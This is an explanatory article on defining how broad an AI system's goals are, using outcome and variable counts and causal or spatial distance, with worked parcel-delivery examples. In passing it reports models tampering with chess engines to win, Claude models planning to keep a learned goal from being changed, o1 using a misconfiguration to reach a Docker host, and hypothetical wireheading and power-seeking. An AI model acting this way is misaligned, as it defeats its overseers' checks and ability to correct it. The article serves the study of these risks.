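# Defining the scope of an AI system's goals by outcome counts and causal reach

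## What the scope of a goal is meant to capture

In AI safety, the scope of a goal is how much of the world the goal is about. A chess program's goal may concern one board until the end of one game. The goal of a system that runs a company's warehouses may concern thousands of shelves for years, and a hypothetical system's goal could cover the whole world with no end date. Writers on the subject call goals like the chess program's narrow and worldwide goals broad. Several believe that a capable system with a broad goal is more dangerous than an equally capable system with a narrow one.

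Testing that claim requires a way to tell which of two goals is broader. One of the two main approaches is to count the outcomes, regions or variables that a goal distinguishes. The other is to measure how far the things a goal depends on are from the system along chains of cause and effect, or to determine whether they are outside the system's task altogether.

### Goals, world models and outcomes

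Both approaches assume a system that plans. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes such a system in rough terms. An artificial agent has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and it does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. The beliefs make up the agent's world model, an internal account of what the world contains and how actions change it. The goal is a ranking of the ways things could turn out.

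PlaNet, a learning agent described by Danijar Hafner and colleagues in 2018, has these parts as separate components. One learned component estimates the environment's current state from what the agent has observed, another predicts how an action will change that state, and a reward model predicts how much reward each state brings. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward and uses the results to refine its plan. The reward model functions as a goal, at least if it has learned to pick out real features of the environment. Most large language models have no such separate parts, and it is an open question how far they have goals in this sense.

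Suppose a delivery firm runs a dispatch agent whose world model contains three parcels, each either delivered or not. Each parcel's delivery status is a *variable*, meaning a question about the world with a fixed set of possible answers. A *state* is a complete set of answers, one for each variable. If 1 means "delivered" and 0 means "not delivered", 101 is the state in which parcels 1 and 3 have arrived and parcel 2 has not. Three variables with two possible answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, from 000 to 111. An *outcome* is the state the world is in once the agent's plan has finished.

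The *ontology* is the whole stock of objects, variables and states that the world model has to work with. The dispatch agent's ontology contains no customers, no weather and no clock, so none of its goals can favour a prompt delivery over a late one. Three goals are possible candidates for it:

- G1: parcel 1 is delivered.
- G2: all parcels are delivered.
- G3: as many parcels delivered as possible.

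G1 and G2 are yes-or-no goals, which a state either meets or doesn't. G3 ranks states by how many parcels have arrived. States that a goal ranks equally form an *outcome class*. G1 puts the states 100 and 111 in the same class because parcel 1 has arrived in both, while G2 and G3 each put them in different classes. Most people would probably call G1 the narrowest of the three, since it concerns a single parcel. It is much less obvious whether G3 is broader than G2, because both concern every parcel.

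The *task environment* is the part of the world in which the system is meant to do its task. For the dispatch agent, this is the firm's delivery round. A *training episode* is one run of the task during training, from a fresh start to a reset. The training process scores what the system did and adjusts the system based on the score. An episode for the dispatch agent could be one simulated day that begins with all three parcels in the depot. The end of the episode matters because an agent whose goal extends past the reset may have a reason to behave well during training so that the adjustments don't change its goal, while an agent whose goal ends with the day gains nothing, by its own ranking, from influencing them.

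Here, "goal" means what the agent itself plans toward, which can differ from what its developers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a toy environment where it earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. During training, there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers gave it more keys than boxes, the agent still competently collected keys, even though most of them had no box to open. The developers' objective was to open boxes, so describing the scope of that objective would not have described the agent's goal.

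### Why breadth matters for safety

The usual concern is that a goal may give an AI system reason to seek power, in a wide sense that includes money, information, computing resources and not being switched off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* classes most of these as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called convergent instrumental goals, meaning things that would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals. Acquiring power helps with many large goals but few small ones. An agent trying to end all infectious disease could use more of nearly everything on the list, while an agent trying to fetch one coffee could use very little of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead, so even the coffee agent has some reason to keep itself running, but only until the coffee arrives.

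This tendency has exceptions in both directions. A system with a narrow goal can still have reason to seize control when doing so is easy. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models play against chess engines. Winning one game is a very narrow goal, yet some of the models tampered with the opponent, in some cases overwriting it entirely. Conversely, a system could have the broad goal of staying subordinate to humans in every situation and for all time, which would seem to discourage taking power. Whether a goal encourages taking power therefore depends on what it favours as well as how much it covers.

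Human history also shows that large effects don't require any individual to have a large goal. People came to dominate the planet without anyone planning over centuries; it was enough that many individuals each made a slightly better tool or explored a little further. Similarly, a large population of AI systems with modest goals could have large effects.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the further objection that an agent may not pursue power even when power would increase the chance of realizing one of its goals, because agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the rest for one. The objection seems right, and it limits what scope can contribute to predicting behaviour. A broad goal gives power more uses, but to predict what an agent will do, one would also have to know how it weighs those uses against everything else it cares about.

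### The definition by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann

The breadth of an AI system's goals is a key part of Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann's account of how current training methods could produce dangerous systems. They argue that such systems may come to plan toward "broadly-scoped" goals, which will tend to lead to power-seeking where they conflict with human interests. The version they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 describes these goals as applying in a wide range of contexts. Their 2025 revision is more specific and lists "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations".

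An endnote to the revision adds more cases. A goal also counts as broader to the extent that it applies in situations where:

- the system could achieve it to an extreme extent;
- it trades off very strongly against another goal;
- the situation is not a central example of what the goal describes;
- the system can influence the result only with low probability.

A goal can have any one of the four items in the main list without the others. The goal of keeping a single canister of nuclear waste sealed for ten thousand years has an enormous timeframe but a scale of only a few cubic metres. Raising this week's grain harvest across the world is a large-scale goal with a short timeframe. The goal of spelling every word correctly applies to almost any task that involves writing, though it concerns nothing bigger than a page. A goal of holding one room at 20 degrees still makes sense in an unforeseen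 earthquake, though it concerns only that room.

The examples that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give divide in the same way. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned to follow instructions in English, also turned out to follow them in French. This is breadth across contexts, and it doesn't involve a larger part of the world. The human desire for approval has grown in scale and timeframe, since it presumably began with local peers and now extends, for some people, to strangers on other continents and to future generations.

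The evidence added in the 2025 revision is similarly mixed. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) observed Anthropic's Claude models planning beyond the end of their episode to keep a learned goal from being changed, which bears on timeframe. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure code and saw them take up harmful behaviours unrelated to code, which bears on the range of tasks. Neither experiment supports the conclusion that a system which misbehaves across many tasks also has goals about the distant future, but someone who reads both as evidence of "broad goals" could easily draw it.

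Part of the trouble is the phrase "applies to". A goal can apply to a situation in the sense that the goal is about what happens there, or in the sense that the system would go on pursuing the goal if it found itself there. Timeframes and scales mostly concern what the goal is about. Ranges of tasks and unprecedented situations mostly concern where the system keeps pursuing it, which might be better described as robustness. *Scope*, a set of speculative notes on concepts of mind, draws a related line between what a value is concerned with and the extent over which it is concerned with it. Its example is utilitarianism, which narrows its concern to one quantity, such as total welfare, and then extends that concern without the usual moral limits. (The notes also equate a value's ambition with large scope, although ambition in the sense of an appetite for power needs separate treatment.)

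The distinction affects one argument for expecting broad goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann suggest that training may favour them because a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler to represent. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions until a particular time step". If training does favour broad goals for this reason, developers cannot count on small training tasks to produce small goals. But removing the language restriction makes the goal apply to more inputs, while removing the time limit makes it concern more of the future. Only the second change obviously gives the system more use for long-lasting power, so the argument may matter much more for time limits even if it is sound for both kinds of restriction.

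The definition also doesn't supply a unit of measurement. It ranks one goal as broader than another only if that goal is at least as broad on all four components and broader on at least one. It can't rank the canister against the grain harvest, because each is broader on a different component and there is no set way to convert years into hectares. Some components are also harder to measure than others. Time has a natural unit, but scale could mean distance, people or money. A count of tasks depends on where one task stops and the next begins, and a situation is unprecedented only relative to some record of training. The definition can still serve its original purpose of describing a worry and gathering evidence about it. But a claim such as "this system's goals are getting broader" has no settled truth conditions until someone picks a component and a way to measure it.

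### Capability, optimization and permission

The scope of a system's goal is distinct from its capability, meaning how well it can predict and bring about results. A chess program can beat every living player with a goal that concerns only the board, and a person with no influence can want world peace. The size of a system's world model is also a poor guide to scope, since a physics model could describe whole galaxies and have no goal about any of them. More accurate predictions make an agent built like PlaNet better at achieving whatever its reward model scores highly, but its goal could cover exactly as much of the world as before. If the reward model is biased, the agent will pursue the wrong thing more competently. Because scope and capability are separate, it is possible, at least in principle, to build systems with narrow, short-term goals without limiting their competence.

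Strength of optimization is how hard a system pushes toward its goal, meaning how many plans it searches and how small an improvement it will still use resources to get. Suppose the dispatch agent has goal G1. One version sends out a van with parcel 1 and stops. Another reserves every van in the depot to raise the chance of delivery from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Both versions have the same goal, which concerns one parcel.

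Here Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's usage differs from the definition of scope as how much of the world a goal is about. They cite an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an agent is already nearly certain that it has achieved its goal but makes larger and larger plans to become more certain. They treat this sensitivity to small probabilities as one way for a goal to be broadly scoped. The danger in the example is real, but calling it breadth makes it harder to see what would fix it. Reducing the goal from three parcels to one would not help, because the agent with G1 can pursue the last tenth of a per cent just as relentlessly. A limit on how hard the agent searches, or on the resources it may use for small gains, would address the problem more directly. The endnote's case of strong trade-offs has a similar problem, since it concerns how much weight a goal has against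 other goals.

The third confusion is with authorization. Companies that deploy AI agents also use "scope" to mean the files, tools and accounts that a user has allowed the agent to touch. These permissions restrict the means an agent may use, whereas goal scope describes the ends it pursues, so an agent can exceed its permissions in pursuit of a very small goal. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1 had found an accidental misconfiguration in a programming environment, used it to reach the Docker host (the machine that runs the environment's isolated software), and obtained hidden information that let it complete a bounded exercise in an unintended way. Similarly, the dispatch agent with G1 might take another firm's van without permission to deliver a single parcel, while an agent with G3 delivers all three parcels using only the vans the firm assigned to it.

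## Counting the outcomes, regions or variables a goal distinguishes

One way to measure the breadth of a goal is to count the distinctions it makes when ranking states. If the dispatch agent ranks two states equally, its goal gives it no reason to burn a litre of fuel turning one into the other. So if the goal concerns parcel 2 for its own sake, it must rank at least two states differently when they differ only in parcel 2. Otherwise, the agent will only make an effort for parcel 2 as a means to something else. Anything a goal is about must therefore affect its ranking of some states, and we can count those effects.

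Counting also fits the way researchers already describe goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a system with goals as one that consistently picks actions it expects to lead to a "favored subset of possible outcomes", and a subset has a size. For goals that come in degrees, the usual tool is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, restates the classical theorem behind it, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved about choices between lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds. Suppose that an agent:

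- can compare any two lotteries;
- has no cycles in its preferences;
- doesn't abruptly reverse a preference when the odds change slightly;
- keeps its preference between two lotteries when someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion.

Such an agent behaves as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function. The function is unique, except that one can multiply it by a positive number or add a constant. Neither operation changes which outcomes are equally good, so the number of outcome classes is the same for every version of the function.

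A count would also give Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's definition of broad goals the unit of measurement it lacks. But the result depends on whether we count outcomes, regions or variables.

### Four counts and the parcel example

Take a world model with a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of possible answers. Four counts are then available:

- The *class count* is the number of outcome classes.
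- The *share* is the number of states that satisfy the goal, divided by the number of all states. A goal that comes in degrees has no single point at which a state satisfies it, so the share here is that of its best-ranked class. The base-2 logarithm of the share, with the sign flipped, converts it to bits. Each bit halves the share, so a share of 1/2 is 1 bit and a share of 1/8 is 3 bits.
- The *variable count* is the number of variables on which the ranking depends. The ranking depends on a variable if there are two states that differ only in that variable and that the goal ranks differently.
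- The *region count* requires someone to sort the variables into regions first, for instance by location. It is the number of regions that contain at least one variable on which the ranking depends.

G1, under which parcel 1 must arrive, puts 100, 101, 110 and 111 in one class and the other four states in another. It has 2 classes, a share of 4 in 8 and a variable count of 1. G2, under which every parcel must arrive, puts 111 in one class and the other seven states in another. It also has 2 classes, but its share is 1 in 8 and its variable count is 3. Under G2, parcel 1 affects the class only when the other two parcels have arrived (as in 011 and 111), but one such pair of states is enough for it to count. G3, under which more parcels are better, has 4 classes, for zero, one, two and three parcels, which contain 1, 3, 3 and 1 states respectively. Its best class has a share of 1 in 8, and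 its variable count is 3.

To count regions, suppose parcels 1 and 2 are going to the harbour district and parcel 3 to the old town. For comparison, the table includes a fourth goal, which requires at least one parcel to arrive.

| Goal | Classes | Best-ranked states, of 8 | Bits | Variables | Districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1: parcel 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G2: all parcels | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
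| G3: as many as possible | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| At least one parcel | 2 | 7 | 0.19 | 3 | 2 |

By the class count, G3 is the broadest of the original three goals, and G1 ties with G2. By the other counts, G2 ties with G3, and G1 is narrower than both. The fourth goal is narrower than G1 in bits, because seven of the eight states satisfy it, but broader than G1 by the variable count, because it depends on as many variables as G2.

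The number of variables a goal depends on limits its class count and its number of bits. A goal that depends on k yes-or-no variables has at most 2^k classes, because those variables have only 2^k combinations of values. Its share is at least 1 in 2^k, so it has at most k bits. G2 has the maximum number of bits but only two classes, the minimum for a goal that distinguishes any outcomes. Neither count puts an upper limit on the number of variables, because a goal can depend on a billion variables and still have two classes and almost no bits. A low class count or a low number of bits is therefore no evidence that a goal depends on few variables.

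### What each count measures

The class count measures how finely a goal grades its results, which makes it a poor measure of how broad the goal is. If the dispatch agent has a clock and the goal "deliver parcel 1 as early as possible within the hour, to the minute", the goal has 61 classes, one for each minute in which the parcel could arrive and one for missing the hour. The goal "no death from cancer in the world" has 2. By the class count, the goal about one parcel is far broader than the goal about every living person. If the firm starts recording delivery times to the nearest ten minutes, most of the parcel goal's classes disappear, although it still concerns the same parcel on the same street.

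How finely a goal grades results seems to matter for safety too, which is a reason to record it. An agent that only needs the parcel to arrive has nothing left to gain once it has arrived, while an agent that gains from every minute saved could always use a faster van or better traffic data. But finer grading makes the agent optimize the same small part of the world more strongly, without making the goal cover more.

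The share fails for a different reason. It measures how demanding a goal is, rather than how much the goal covers. The goal of setting a million-position dial to one particular position has a share of one in a million, or about 20 bits, yet it concerns a single dial. In a country of 20 million households, the goal that at least one has electricity tonight depends on what happens in all 20 million homes. But every combination except a total blackout satisfies it, so it has practically no bits. The bits increase with breadth when a goal requires everything to go right. With one yes-or-no variable for each of about 8 billion people, the cancer goal comes to about 8 billion bits. When a goal only requires something to go right somewhere, adding more places makes it easier to satisfy, so the bits fall.

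The variable count is right or close to right in all four of these cases. It is 1 for the timed delivery, 1 for the dial, 20 million for the electricity goal and about 8 billion for the cancer goal. It also excludes things that matter to the agent only as means. For example, the van's fuel doesn't add to the count if the agent doesn't care whether the tank is full or empty once it is settled which parcels arrive.

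However, the variable count treats a weak preference the same as a strong one. Suppose that delivering parcel 1 is worth 98 points to an agent and delivering each of the other two is worth 1. The agent's goal is almost entirely about parcel 1, but its variable count is 3, the same as if it valued the parcels equally. With a utility function, one can partly fix this by weighting each variable by its share of the total utility, so that parcel 1 makes up 98 per cent of what the agent cares about. These shares are meaningful because rescaling the function does not change the ratios between differences in utility. But the method works well only when the utility is a sum of separate contributions. Under G2, no parcel is worth anything without the other two, so there is no obvious way to divide the value among them.

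The other weakness concerns variables that each cover a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, discuss the goal "make paperclips", which they point out is compatible with an AI taking over the Earth's resources and launching colonisation projects to get more from other planets. A world model could represent everything this goal cares about as a single number, the total of paperclips in existence. The variable count would then be 1, as it is for G1. (All four counts depend on how the model describes the world, and the variable count plainly does so here.)

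The region count is meant for goals like that of an AI that wants more paperclips anywhere. If the model records paperclips planet by planet, this goal covers every planet in the model. If the model records only the total, there is nothing to sort into regions. The region count can also miss breadth within a small space. If regions are buildings, a goal about every patient record in one data centre covers only one region, even though it concerns millions of people. The region count is probably most useful as a supplement to the variable count, because it can distinguish a goal that depends on variables in one place from a goal that depends on the same number of variables spread across a hundred places. The variable count still comes closest to what people mean by breadth, provided the variables are roughly comparable in size.

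### Optimization power in bits

AI safety researchers have counted outcomes and variables since at least 2008. Three of the best-known proposals use counts similar to those above, but none defines goal scope by its count.

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a way to measure how strongly a mind steers the world toward outcomes it prefers. The method requires the mind's preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of the outcome space, which can be a count if the space is finite. Yudkowsky counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the mind reached, then divides by the total number of outcomes. The mind's optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of this fraction.

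If an agent with G3 delivers two of its three parcels, it reaches a state such as 110. Four of the eight states are at least as good (110, 101, 011 and 111), so the agent has exerted 1 bit of optimization power. If it delivers all three parcels, only one state is at least as good and the figure rises to 3 bits. An agent with G2 that delivers two parcels gets 0 bits, because under G2 every state is at least as good as a failure. For a yes-or-no goal, Yudkowsky's figure equals the share in bits when the agent succeeds. The figure measures what the agent achieved relative to its goal, so it falls on a day when the van breaks down, even though the goal hasn't changed.

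The figure also depends on what would have happened without the agent. Yudkowsky describes it as the improbability of the event "in the absence of optimization". *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of his measure and some alternatives, represents this baseline as a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Suppose that each of the three parcels would have had a 90 per cent chance of arriving anyway, independently of the others. The chance that all three arrive is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, and an agent with G2 that succeeds has exerted less than half a bit instead of 3. The agent's goal is the same however reliable the postal service is, so it would be odd to treat the lower figure as a sign of a narrower goal.

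An example from Yudkowsky shows that a goal can require few bits of optimization and still have broad effects. A single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and you don't know which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position takes one bit, the same as delivering parcel 1 in the model with eight states, but the outcome affects everyone alive.

The same example also includes something closer to a variable count. Forcing the switch into a known position requires moving some disorder elsewhere, for instance by emitting a photon of waste heat, and nobody cares what happens to that photon. Yudkowsky argues that preferences have to divide the world into variables that matter to the agent and variables that don't, because otherwise the second law of thermodynamics would rule out optimization. If he is right, no workable goal can depend on every variable in a complete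 physical description of the world, since every agent needs somewhere to put its waste heat. The post doesn't count the variables that matter or compare goals by how many they have.

### Low impact and relative reachability

Armstrong and Levinstein count variables in order to limit what an AI does to the world. They imagine an AI with an ordinary task, such as filtering spam, and subtract a penalty from its utility:

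U = u − μR

Here u is the utility from the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world and μ sets how heavily that impact counts. To define R, they describe the world by a very long list of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds go into the same cell if they agree on every item in the list. For each cell, the AI estimates the probability that the world ends up there if someone turns the AI on and if nobody does. R is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all cells. For instance, if turning the AI on would change the probability of some cell from 20 to 50 per cent, R is at least 0.3.

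Armstrong and Levinstein think that controlling a superintelligent AI would require millions or even billions of such variables. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The dispatch agent's 3 yes-or-no variables make 8 cells, while 300 would make about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This growth is intended, because the AI would have to find a harmful way to raise u without disturbing any of the variables, and each added variable should make that harder.

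The list is about the AI's effects, and the AI's task need not involve anything on it. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the goal of filtering spam from one account is compatible with shutting down the entire internet. A goal with a very low variable count can therefore lead to actions with enormous effects, because the count includes only the variables in the goal, not the others the agent might change while pursuing it.

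Adding the penalty also greatly increases the variable count. The spam filter's original utility u depends on the contents of one account, but the combined utility U also responds to the air pressure in Dhaka and billions of other things. (Strictly, it responds to their probabilities, and Armstrong and Levinstein point out that R is not a utility function in the usual sense, so the definition has to be stretched a little to apply.) The penalty therefore makes a narrow goal extremely broad by this measure, even though its purpose was to make the AI leave nearly everything alone. The count is arguably correct, since the AI now does care about all those things, but it doesn't show whether the AI wants to change them or wants them to stay as they would have been without it. A high count is therefore limited evidence of danger, although an AI that wants to leave billions of things unchanged isn't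 automatically harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful one could take control of the world and set every variable to whatever value it wanted. They intend the penalty to stop the AI before it gets that far.

Naiff and Goel's later review of such proposals, *Low-impact agency* (2023), still calls the formalization of low impact elusive. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) credits Armstrong and Levinstein with stressing that the description of the environment's states must be meaningful, and treats relative reachability as a concrete measure that followed their abstract discussion.

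Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, introduced that measure to stop agents from causing needless damage during a task. A simpler penalty asks whether the agent can still return to some baseline state, such as the state it started in. The trouble is that breaking one vase makes the return impossible and so does breaking a hundred, so both get the maximum penalty. Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent has made harder to reach. If b is the baseline state, c is the current state and reach(c, x) is how easily the agent can get from c to x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is:

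d = average over all states x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(c, x), 0)

Only losses count, so a state that has become easier to reach doesn't offset one that the agent has cut off.

Suppose a room contains only vases, and the agent can break any vase but mend none. The baseline is the room with every vase intact, and reach is 1 for any state the agent can eventually get to. Breaking one vase cuts off every state in which that vase is whole, which is half of them, so d is 0.5. Breaking a second cuts off half of the remaining states and brings d to 0.75. After ten vases d is about 0.999, and it can never exceed 1. More damage does bring a larger penalty, but the tenth vase adds almost nothing to it, whereas a count of broken vases would go up by one each time. The choice between counting states and counting variables therefore makes a large practical difference, even for the same room.

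In experiments, counting states was enough to distinguish small damage from large. Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares. In one, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could take a short path that pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or a slightly longer path that pushed the box aside. Neither push allowed an exact return to the starting state, because even after pushing the box back, the agent would be on the wrong side of it. Agents with no penalty, or with the simpler penalty, pushed the box into the corner. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer path nearly every time with each of the three baselines tested.

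The measure is hard to use on larger problems because its exact form compares every ordered pair of states. The dispatch agent's 8 states make 64 pairs, but with 30 parcels there would be about 10^18. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, and giving more weight to states people care about, perhaps learned from human feedback.

As with the low-impact list, the count concerns what the agent does, and a separate term of the formula represents the agent's goal. *AI Safety* (Krakovna, 2018), a post on the same work, describes an agent's side effect as a disruption that is "unnecessary for achieving its objective". A robot that has to carry boxes across a room has the same objective whether it walks around the vase or knocks it over. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replaced the penalty with a reward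 for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, again to prevent side effects.

### Goal complexity

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) classifies AI agents by goal complexity, autonomy, efficacy and generality. Its scale for goal complexity has six levels. An entity at level 0 has no goal and so isn't an agent. An agent at level 1 can pursue a single goal fairly directly, and one at level 2 can pursue a single goal that takes a more complicated sequence of actions. Agents at level 3 can break a goal into subgoals, and those at level 4 can balance and sequence many subgoals that may be difficult in themselves. An agent at level 5 can also generate its own goals without a fixed limit and interpret underspecified objectives.

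The levels describe how difficult a goal an agent can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples run from turning off a light switch to choosing the right interest rate for a national economy, and they suggest the length of the plan a task requires as one proxy. Complexity and breadth increase together in these examples, since an interest rate affects a whole country, but they don't have to. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent that wants the world saved and knows which way to set the switch has a one-step plan, which would put it at level 1 even though its goal concerns everybody. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that the possible variations in the board game Go outnumber the atoms in the universe, yet a program that wants to win one game has a goal about only one board.

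Another measure they suggest, Kolmogorov complexity, can even decrease as a goal gets broader. This is the length of the shortest possible description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it. If the delivery firm has a million parcels, a goal about one of them has to specify which one, which takes about 20 bits. A goal about all the parcels doesn't need those bits, so its description is shorter. If training favours simple goals, low complexity in this sense may be a reason to expect a broad goal.

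## Measuring how far a goal's concerns lie from the system

A thermostat might have the goal that its sensor reads 23 °C, or the goal that the room is at 23 °C. Each goal depends on one variable, so both have a variable count of 1. But holding a lighter near the sensor in a freezing room would satisfy the first goal but not the second. The goals differ in how far the relevant facts lie from the thermostat, so we need a measure of distance.

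### Shimi's definition of locality

Adam Shimi (2020), in *Locality of goals*, proposed such a measure. The locality of a goal reflects how far from the system one must look to check whether the system has achieved it. He gives three examples, starting with the most local:

- The system's sensor reads 23.
- The room stays at 23 °C.
- Nobody in the whole world dies of cancer.

Shimi expects systems at the two ends of this range to fail in different ways. A system with a goal about its own input might *wirehead*, meaning it tampers with the signal that measures its performance. A system with a goal about the outside world might instead gather resources, or destroy things its goal doesn't include.

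To define locality more precisely, Shimi takes some model of the world that contains the system. He then looks for the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains enough to evaluate the goal. If the ball has radius r, then, up to a constant:

locality = 1 / r

A sensor 10 centimetres from the thermostat's controller gives a locality of 10 per metre, and a room that extends 5 metres from the controller gives 0.2 per metre. For the cancer goal, the ball has to include people on the far side of the Earth, about 12,700 km away in a straight line, so the locality is less than a ten-millionth per metre. The radii are easier to compare than their reciprocals, and a larger radius means a less local goal.

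Shimi also considers centring the ball anywhere and adding the distance between the system and the centre to the radius. He expects this to give similar numbers. If we choose the ball with the smallest sum, the numbers are identical. Any ball that contains the relevant facts fits inside a ball around the system whose radius is the sum, so the sum can't be less than r. Centring the ball on the system gives exactly r.

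The measure grew partly out of a way of sorting goals that Shimi credits to a conversation with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Imagine a boundary around the system, with inputs coming in and outputs going out. A goal can concern:

- the input, as with the thermostat that wants a certain sensor reading;
- the output, as with a robot that just twitches and doesn't even try to keep twitching;
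- the internals, as with a very depressed person who only wants to feel good;
- the environment, which covers most human goals.

Many goals mix these categories. Measuring distance helps distinguish goals within the environment category, which includes both a warm room and a world without cancer deaths. The categories are still needed to separate goals about a system's inputs, outputs and internals, since these are usually all close to it. This can matter for predicting failures, because a goal about a sensor reading gives a system reason to tamper with the sensor, while the robot that just twitches has no such reason.

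### Dennett's thermostat

The thermostat example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict its behaviour. He applied this to thermostats, within limits. A thermostat has no concept of a room, of heat or of a boiler, so at most it believes that some quantity is too low or too high and that a certain action will correct it. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other sensors and controls.

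Dennett then imagines improving the device with a camera that can recognize shivering people, hearing so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, finds a cheap and reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the device harder to reuse for another job. If someone installed it in a water tank, for example, it would detect the difference because a tank has no shivering occupants. Eventually it could do no other job without internal changes. Dennett thinks that its beliefs and goals are then about heat and that particular room, although other interpretations remain possible in principle.

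Shimi concludes that the simple thermostat's goal is about its sensor, whereas the goals of humans and the improved device are about the world. The claim about the simple thermostat goes a little beyond Dennett, who allowed that its states are about its boiler in a thin sense, because it is attached to that boiler. As for the improved device, one with a camera and a map could still have only the goal of a sensor reading of 23, and its extra knowledge would help it find a lighter to heat the sensor. Shimi himself says that locality concerns how much a system cares about the world beyond its input, which is separate from how it builds a world model. Better senses and more knowledge make a goal about the room possible, and probably make it the better guess. A more direct test would be to show the device people shivering while its sensor reads 23, and see whether it turns on the boiler.

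### Distance in time

If the world model includes time, the ball also extends into the past and the future. Shimi illustrates this with more twitching robots. One wants to maximize its twitching in the next second, another in the next two seconds, and so on up to one that wants to maximize it over the whole future. These goals all concern the robot's own body, so the distance in space hardly changes while the distance in time grows without limit.

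Shimi doesn't provide a way to convert seconds into metres, so it is probably best to report distance in time and distance in space separately. Using the speed of light, as physicists do, would make one day equal to about 26 billion kilometres, so any goal with a deadline next week would look enormous compared with a goal about everything on Earth in the next minute.

Distance in time also affects which failures to expect. A thermostat whose goal is for its sensor to read 23 for the next minute has little reason to seek power. If the goal covers the next thousand years, the thermostat has reason to secure its electricity supply and keep people away from the sensor, even though the goal still concerns only a tiny region of space.

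A goal that extends only a short distance in time is *short-sighted*, which Shimi distinguishes from short-term. A short-term goal, such as wanting an ice cream, disappears once the agent has achieved it, while a long-term goal, such as maintaining world peace, is never finished. A goal can be both short-sighted and long-term, as with Shimi's example of an agent that, at every time t in hours, needs to eat an ice cream between t − 4 and t + 4. Checking the goal at noon only requires looking at the period from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. At 1 p.m. the agent still has the goal, but the period now runs from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.

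This requires the agent at noon to care only about the current period. If it also cares about every later period, its goal extends indefinitely into the future, and it might reasonably want to own an ice-cream factory. Shimi's formula could describe either agent, but the first is much safer. It has no reason to plan beyond 4 p.m., while the second has reason to prevent anyone from ever changing its goal.

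### Causal steps and metres

Shimi suggests that the world model could be a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects without ever forming a loop. Distance in a causal graph is a number of arrows. Suppose that the delivery firm's dispatch agent issues an order, which sends out a van, which brings parcel 1 to a customer's doorstep:

dispatch order → van → doorstep

G1, the goal that parcel 1 arrives, concerns an event two causal steps from the agent's order. If the customer lives 4 km from the depot, that event is also 4 km away.

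Metres and steps can rank goals in opposite orders. A file on a server 10,000 km away may be one step from the agent's command. A tidy shelf in the depot, 20 metres away, may be three steps from the agent's message if a foreman has to read the message and instruct a worker, who then tidies the shelf. Steps are probably more informative for a software agent, since each one is something the agent has to influence and something that can go wrong, and a network connection makes metres much less important. But the number of steps depends on how much detail the graph includes. Adding the loading bay to the graph adds a step without changing the distance in metres.

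A step count also needs a rule about which direction to count in. Suppose the driver scans the parcel at the doorstep and the scan appears in the agent's delivery log. The log is part of the agent's input, so a goal about the log is extremely local by Shimi's definition. Yet the log is three steps forward from the dispatch order, one more than the doorstep. If we count backwards from the log instead, the doorstep is only one step away. An agent that can edit its own log could also record a delivery without sending the van or having the parcel scanned, which is the kind of tampering Shimi associates with local goals.

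Neither unit measures how many things a goal concerns. G1 involves one doorstep, while G2, that all parcels arrive, and G3, that as many as possible arrive, each involve three. But all three goals are the same distance from the system, because each doorstep is two steps from a dispatch order.

### Joe Collman's objections

The most detailed criticism of locality is Joe Collman's long comment on Shimi's post. Shimi and Collman belonged to a group of four that studied goal-directedness together, according to *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, which they and colleagues wrote to introduce the series that includes the post. Shimi replied to two other readers in the thread but not to Collman. He had already described his definition as far from a formalization.

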